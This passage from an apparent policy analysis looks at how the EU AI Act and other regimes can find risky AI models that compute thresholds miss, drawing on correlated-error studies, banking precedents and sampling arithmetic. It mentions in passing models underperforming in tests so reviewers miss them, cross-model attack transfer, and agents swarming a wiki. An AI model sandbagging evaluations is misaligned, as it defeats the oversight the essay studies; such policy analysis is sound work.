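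The AI Act's wording also suits single powerful models better than groups of modest ones, because it defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out that in finance the term refers to the breakdown of a whole system, and the evidence for it is that the parts move together. Carey argues that the Act recognises systemic risk in models but handles it poorly in the products built on them, which may escape close oversight unless their use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

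### How correlation changes the odds

Suppose n systems each fail with probability p in a given year, and the correlation between any two of them is r. If r is 0, one system's failure says nothing about another's. If r is 1, they all fail or none does. The expected number of failures is np whatever the correlation, but the variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from np, depends heavily on it:

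variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the systems are independent, the bracket equals 1 and the total variance is the sum of the individual variances. Correlation adds r × p × (1 − p) to that sum each time a system is paired with one of the n − 1 others.

For 100 systems, each with a 1% chance of failure, the variance is 0.99 when r is 0, and the standard deviation (its square root) is about 1. When r is 0.3, the bracket is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, which raises the variance to 30.4 and the standard deviation to about 5.5. The table compares four ways the 100 systems could fail, with each system's chance of failure at 1% in every row.

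| How the systems fail | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 1.0 | About 1 in 13 million |
| A shared flaw with a 0.3% chance hits all 100, and each can also fail alone (r = 0.3) | 1 | 5.5 | 0.3% |
| A shared flaw with a 3.3% chance hits about 31 of them (r = 0.3) | 1 | 5.5 | 3.3% |
| A shared flaw with a 1% chance hits all 100 (r = 1) | 1 | 9.9 | 1% |

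The chance of ten or more failures is under one in ten million when systems fail independently, but rises to 1% when one flaw affects every system. The two middle rows have the same correlation, but a large failure is eleven times more likely in one than in the other. An overseer therefore needs to know what the systems share as well as how strongly their failures correlate.

Testing the systems individually would not distinguish between the four rows, because each system would show the same 1% failure rate. Adding more systems doesn't necessarily reduce the relative variation. With 10,000 independent systems, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 10, or 0.1% of the systems. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 545, or 5.4%, almost the same share as with 100 systems.

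### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of language models' errors. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

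Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A hospital and its backup supplier may therefore gain less protection than they expect by choosing different leading models.

Older commercial systems also failed on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined eleven datasets, each processed by systems from three companies. In one test of recognising spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent.

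Improving one company's system did little for people whom every system served badly. When a company's system improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. If a regulator pressed each company to lower its own error rate, every company could succeed while much the same people remained badly served.

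Shared components explain some of this. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained models for related tasks, such as predicting someone's employment and health insurance, using data about either the same people or different people from the same population. They divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. Sharing data generally raised this ratio but barely changed average accuracy, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the difference.

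Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared base, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the base model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the small dataset. How a developer adapted the base model also mattered, so knowing that two products share one isn't enough to predict that they will fail the same people.

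#### The effect of difficult questions

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) disputes how much of this agreement comes from similarity between models. Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two unrelated models each fail 5% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones on a test with equal numbers of each. Each model fails 25% of the test, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 6.25% of questions. They actually both fail on 10.25%, a correlation of 0.21 without any shared flaw.

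When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement in the data that Kim and colleagues used disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But this adjustment can hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, because the method classed any question they all missed as hard. Adding other companies' models revealed the similarity. Jo and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the excess agreement in the original data came from question difficulty or from real similarity between the models.

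If every product fails the same person, the cause makes no difference to them, but it matters to an overseer choosing a remedy. A wider choice of suppliers would help if the models share a flaw, but not if the task is too hard for all of them.

Recent work on software suggests that similar models can share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with five independent programs. The paper also cites research in which attacks designed for one model worked against others with a similar structure, so an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to use it against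 many products.

None of these results gives a value of r for the formula, because they measure wrong answers on tests, not harmful failures that happen at the same time. But they do make it hard to defend the assumption that models fail completely independently.

### When many employers use one algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms.

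They prove that for some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it. The proof relies on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must be better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. A firm must also do better when its rival ranks less accurately. Under these conditions, an independent ranking can help the firm that chooses second, because it may still get its own first choice instead of the shared algorithm's runner-up.

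For example, suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. The staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
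|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get $123,600. They would have got $124,100 if both had relied on their staff. The loss is less than half a percent, and a much more accurate algorithm would turn it into a gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related model that monoculture in hiring does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

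*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that screened people with algorithms from one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm for each position used the results to recommend or reject them. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, more than chance would predict. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The two groups of jobs differed, so the shared supplier may not explain the whole gap in results.

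The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the supplier's models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people apply to only a few jobs, and an applicant would have to try 25 positions from a realistic range to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the algorithms decided independently, ten would be enough. Models that score a few games almost certainly take too little compute to come near a legal threshold.

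In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that rejection by an algorithm matters mainly if it changes who gets a job. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Under a shared algorithm, someone turned down by one firm may be next on the list at another. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so he is partly qualifying his own earlier warning.

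Simulations by Kim and colleagues support both sides. In one, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. When each firm instead filled exactly one job, a shared model gave successful applicants employers they liked better, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from.

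The argument about fixed jobs does not apply to every use of AI. If 50 hospitals use tools that miss the same rare tumour, no other patient gains from the missed diagnosis. The same is true of wrong advice about medicines, or of a security flaw that lets attackers into many companies at once. Hedden and Raghavan also note that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions, and that point does apply here. An agency that found 60 products running on the same base model could look for a shared flaw with one review.

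Markets can also correct some of the similarity in models' choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers. The models agreed strongly on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. Chatbots that give the same wrong answer don't face the kind of pressure that drives customers away from a carrier when it fills up or becomes expensive.

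### What financial authorities know about shared suppliers

For several years, financial authorities have treated shared AI suppliers as a possible source of instability. The Financial Stability Board (2024) warned that AI could increase dependence on outside suppliers and cause markets to move together. For instance, if many banks use the same model to judge risk, they may all try to sell the same assets on the same day.

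A follow-up report from the Financial Stability Board (2025) examined financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers, including how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the board found regulators still at an "early stage" in tracking these risks, partly because they lack data. An AI agency would probably find the task harder, because bank supervisors have inspectors, reporting rules and decades of experience with outside suppliers.

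The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report, proposes 12 practices for financial firms. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), they include managing concentration in the supply chain and planning how to keep operating if a supplier fails. The proposals are not binding, and they leave much of the work to individual firms. A bank can find out which model it uses more easily than how many of its competitors use the same one.

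One supplier's mistake has already caused this kind of failure outside AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Reviewing each affected organisation separately beforehand would have revealed little unless someone had also counted how many used the same software.

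### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision is a test case for raising a size threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, American law applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised that figure to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for banks above $100 billion. Congress wanted to concentrate the strictest rules on the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

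Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. They were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day when regulators closed the bank. Signature Bank failed that weekend and First Republic followed in May. All three had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the range for which the 2018 law had allowed lighter rules.

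The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first. It also criticised supervisors for acting too slowly, and said that changes after 2018 had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. It estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

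Others dispute how much the lighter rules mattered. Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when it relaxed them, rejected the review's account of his policies. Supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems and had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed. The Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time concentrated on a severe recession with falling interest rates, so an earlier test might have missed the danger from rising ones. Withdrawals over those two days came to about 85% of the bank's deposits, and liquidity rules do not require a bank to survive a run of that size.

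The stricter rules would probably have forced the bank to deal with its weaknesses sooner, but it is much less certain that they would have saved it. The more relevant lesson for AI is that the threshold sorted banks by size, while the danger came from a problem that banks of all sizes shared. Rising interest rates had left American banks with about $620 billion in unrealised losses on their bonds by the end of 2022. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were both too small for the law's strictest tier, yet when they failed, the government invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all their depositors.

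The comparison with banks is limited because frightened depositors can spread a failure from one bank to another within hours, while a wrong answer from one chatbot does not make a competitor's chatbot fail. AI products are more like banks before a run, which hold similar assets without knowing how many other banks do.

### Risks that regulators rank as low

In two 2012 papers, the British legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin studied how regulators handle low-ranked risks. They observed that regulators who rank firms by risk concentrate on the highest-risk firms, although most of the firms they regulate are usually low-risk. They argued that regulators still need a plan for low-risk firms, partly because small risks can accumulate and a firm's risk can change after the regulator ranks it.

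Black and Baldwin also separate activities that are low-risk by nature from dangerous ones that good management keeps safe. In AI, a small translation model may be harmless because it can do little, while a strong chatbot may be harmless because its developer maintains good filters. The chatbot needs checking again if the developer changes the filters, even though its compute and abilities stay the same.

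They used the research literature and a survey of regulators to compile methods, such as information campaigns and inspections on a single theme, that address low-ranked risks with fewer resources than inspecting every firm. Themed inspections suit combined risk particularly well because they check many firms for the same problem. An AI agency could put the same 200 questions about medicines to the 40 chatbots in the earlier example. If each test took half a staff-day, the tests would take 20 staff-days in total, the same as one full review, and would show which wrong answers the chatbots shared.

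### How much other rules already cover

Many of these products already have a regulator. Medical authorities oversee diagnostic software, and bank supervisors can examine how a bank uses models. The Financial Stability Board concluded in a 2024 report that existing financial rules address many of the weaknesses AI could create, though more work might be needed. The AI Act imposes separate duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, regardless of a model's training compute, but lawmakers have postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027.

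However, sector rules usually examine one organisation at a time. American guidance on hiring discrimination compares how often an employer selects people from different groups for a particular job. Twenty-five employers could each pass that test while all rejecting the same person. Looking only at the total can also hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, pymetrics' algorithms recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, and only ratios below 80% invite scrutiny. But Bommasani and colleagues found ratios below 80% in about 11% of the individual positions they could test.

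In other cases, the shared base model may be above the threshold. EU law requires the provider of such a model to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and if 60 of 100 products run on the model, a correction to it can reach all 60. This is a good reason not to give each product its own full review. The reason is weaker for open-weight models, because companies may keep running old copies and several popular open-weight models are below 10^25 FLOP. The four risks specified in the EU's code of practice also do not include ordinary mistakes about medicines or tumours.

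The strongest reason for caution is that there is still little evidence of large correlated harm from AI. The studies cover answers to test questions, simulated markets and rejected job applications, and none documents a disaster in which many AI products failed together. That may change as more organisations rely on the same few models. For now, the evidence better supports a government asking makers of widely used products which base model their products use than putting every small developer under the duties designed for the largest.

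## Finding the models that a threshold misses

Asking product makers which base model they use would reveal some shared risks, but it would not find a model that needed a full review and never got one. The EU has four ways to find such a model: the Commission can designate it, a panel of scientists can issue an alert, companies that build on it can complain, and insiders can report it.

### Designating a model below 10^25 FLOP

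Under Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of covered models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. According to Prighter's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the Commission must consider the model's size, training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, test results, and number of users.

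The Act does not say how to weigh the criteria, which can conflict. Kimi K2.5, for example, is below the compute threshold but outscores GPT-4, which is above it, and nobody has a full count of Kimi's users. The European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models behind AI agents, which would let officials designate a model mainly for what it can do unsupervised.

Officials first have to notice the model, since its provider has no duty to notify them. They can then demand documents, as they can from any provider of a general-purpose model. Their power to evaluate the model themselves is narrower. Article 92 allows an evaluation when a provider's documents are not enough to check its compliance, or to investigate the risks of a model already classed as having systemic risk. For a closed model below the threshold, the Commission may therefore have to decide largely on the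 basis of documents, public benchmarks and what its staff can learn as ordinary customers.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but the request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. As far as public accounts show, the Commission had not designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026.

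### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The alert must name a contact at the provider and state the facts and reasons behind it.

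*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60, must approve it. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to close it or take action, such as requesting information or starting an evaluation. The office can ask for more information before the two weeks begin.

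Getting evidence is harder, because the expert leading a task can see a provider's confidential documents only with the support of at least 20 members and after showing that the work is impossible without the documents. Even then, the AI Office can refuse. The regulation also provides pay only for tasks that the office requested, so experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative may not be paid. This is a poor arrangement, because unrequested work is the most likely to find a model the office has overlooked.

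The Brussels Times reports that the panel had held its first meeting by the end of July. In November, its chair and vice-chair met the Act's other advisory bodies. No alert has become public, but the panel may have sent one privately, because the transparency rule requires it to publish its opinions and recommendations and does not explicitly mention alerts.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model often knows the model's faults better than officials do. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such a company complain to the AI Office. The company must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give enough information for the office to assess the alleged breach.

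This channel is badly suited to finding missed models because a complaint has to allege that the provider broke the rules, and a provider below 10^25 FLOP has no duty under Article 55 to assess its model's risks. The customer could complain about missing documentation, but many companies will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on, especially under their own name. Members of the public cannot use the channel. The office's general complaints tool excludes the duties for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

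The whistleblower tool is more promising. It opened in November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen 2025, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously and should hear back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has an inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who made the report.

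According to AIWI, which publishes guidance for AI whistleblowers, the office can assess a concern even if no law has been broken. An engineer at a small firm that has followed every rule could therefore report that a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is alarmingly good at designing pathogens. But legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, and anonymity offers little protection in a company of ten people.

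| Tool | Who can start it | What it needs | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | The Commission | Evidence of equivalent capabilities or impact | None |
| Panel alert | Panel members | Stated facts and reasons, and 31 votes | None |
| Downstream complaint | A company that builds on the model | A reasoned claim of a breach, and the company's identity | No public figures |
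| Whistleblower report | An insider | An account of a danger or breach | No public figures |

Companies and insiders may have used the last two tools without anyone outside the AI Office knowing. Each year, the Office could publish how many reports it received and how many of them concerned models below the threshold, without revealing anything confidential.

### Light duties for every model

All four tools depend on somebody becoming suspicious. A law can instead require a little information about every model. The EU partly does this by requiring documentation for models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more, but providers keep the documents until officials ask for them. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires only providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so the provider of a smaller model does not have to tell the AI Office if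 the model helps somebody attack a hospital.

Extending that duty would take fairly little staff time. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, and about 290 of them were not on its list of models above 10^25. If each of those 290 models led to two reports a year and an official spent half a day on each report, the work would take 290 staff-days a year, or 1.3 staff-years.

China checks generative AI services before the public can use them, without applying a compute threshold. Since August 2023, companies offering these services to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. A product that only connects to an already filed model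 can go through a simpler registration.

The company does most of the testing. Under the technical standard of February 2024, it checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It also asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The provincial internet regulator examines the results and can run its own tests of the service before sending the file to the national agency.

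Most of the 31 risks concern what a service says, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model with a hidden ability to hack could pass by answering politely and refusing obviously harmful requests. Filing also misses models that a company uses only internally. It is therefore a weak way to find dangerous capabilities. It is also a tool of censorship, and an EU register need not copy the harms that come with that.

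A filing requirement gives officials a list of what is on the market. If EU staff spent five days on each of 238 filings a year, they would use 5.4 of the 24 staff-years in the earlier examples. A register with only a name, a contact, a release date and an estimate of training compute would need almost no review, and would let the AI Office draw a random sample of models, which it cannot do well now.

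### Estimating the miss rate

Suppose an agency picks 30 uncovered models at random, reviews each one fully and finds none that warranted it. That is reassuring, but 30 clean results could also be luck. If a share p of all uncovered models warrant review, then

chance of no finding in n reviews = (1 − p)^n

If the true share p is 10% and the number of reviews n is 30, the chance of a clean sample is about 4%. Statisticians usually find the value of p that would make a clean sample only 5% likely, and rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. That value is close to 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty clean reviews therefore can't rule out a true share of up to about 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300.

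The table prices each sample at 20 staff-days per review, the rate used in the earlier screening example, and 220 staff-days to a staff-year.

| Clean reviews | Highest plausible share of missed models | Staff-days | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 600 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1,200 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,000 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 | 27.3 |

The agency has enough staff for the first sample. The last, of 300 models, would take more than its 24 staff-years, and there may not be that many models to draw from. If the uncovered group is the 290 or so models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the agency could review 30, find no missed models, and still have up to 26 among the rest. To bring that number near zero, it would have to review almost every model. It could pool samples over ten years, but by then the early ones would describe models that nobody trains any more.

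The calculation also assumes that reviews never miss a dangerous model. If reviewers recognise only half of the dangerous models, perhaps because some models underperform in tests, 30 clean results are compatible with a true share as high as 19%. If reviews miss nothing but one of the 30 results is positive, the best estimate is one in 30, or about ten of the 290 models, with an upper limit of 15%.

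An agency that only wants to catch missed models would do better to start with models that have high benchmark scores, many users or training data from biology than to choose at random. But it can't learn much about the rest from a sample of suspicious models, so it needs at least some random reviews to know how well its threshold works. Open-weight models are easy to include because staff can download them. Reviewing closed models may require the provider's consent because of the limits in Article 92.

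### Signs that a threshold is failing

An overseer should worry, even without a sample, if serious incidents are traced to uncovered models, if models are designated only after harm has occurred, or if reviews of covered models never find anything wrong.

The incidents known so far mostly involve large developers, but tracing an incident takes luck. Between May and July 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, which had identified themselves as OpenAI's. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when. If the agents had run on a model below the threshold and had not identified their developer, the researchers would have had much less evidence for tracing them.

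Once the Commission has designated some models, its designations will be simple to track. For each one, it could publish the dates of the model's release, the first warning about it, the first known harm and the decision to designate it. If the harm usually came before the decision, the Commission would be identifying models that the threshold missed, but too late to prevent that harm.

A run of clean reviews among covered models is harder to interpret. The developers may be careful, the threshold may be so low that it covers harmless models, or the reviewers may be missing problems. Even after fifteen clean reviews, 18% of covered models could still have a serious fault. A second team could test the last explanation by repeating a few of the reviews without seeing the first team's results. The AI Office has announced no full reviews and no designations, so outsiders cannot yet look for either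 pattern.

### Whether the search takes staff from the covered models

Every reporting channel needs somebody to read what comes in, and the people who can judge a whistleblower's report are the same ones who can evaluate a frontier model. The workload can also jump suddenly. The European Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 of them in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 in 2024. It believes AI tools recommending the office were partly responsible. Its inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492, so much of the extra work was probably sorting complaints.

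Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The staff time needed to look for other models gives her argument some support. Suppose the AI Office received 500 complaints and whistleblower reports a year. Handling them at half a day each would take 250 staff-days, extending incident reporting to smaller models would take 290, and reviewing a random 30 would take 600. The total of 1,140 staff-days is over a fifth of the unit's review time, enough for 57 full reviews at 20 days each.

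The random sample is the largest item and the easiest to postpone, since no complainant is waiting for a reply. An office that always puts covered models first will probably never get to it, and so won't know how many models it is missing. Outside experts could do much of the reviewing. If the 60 panel members each gave 20 days a year, as in the earlier example, 30 random reviews would use half of their time. The Commission would have to pay them, because the AI Office would have asked for the work. The AI Office's staff would still have to choose the sample, arrange access and check the results.
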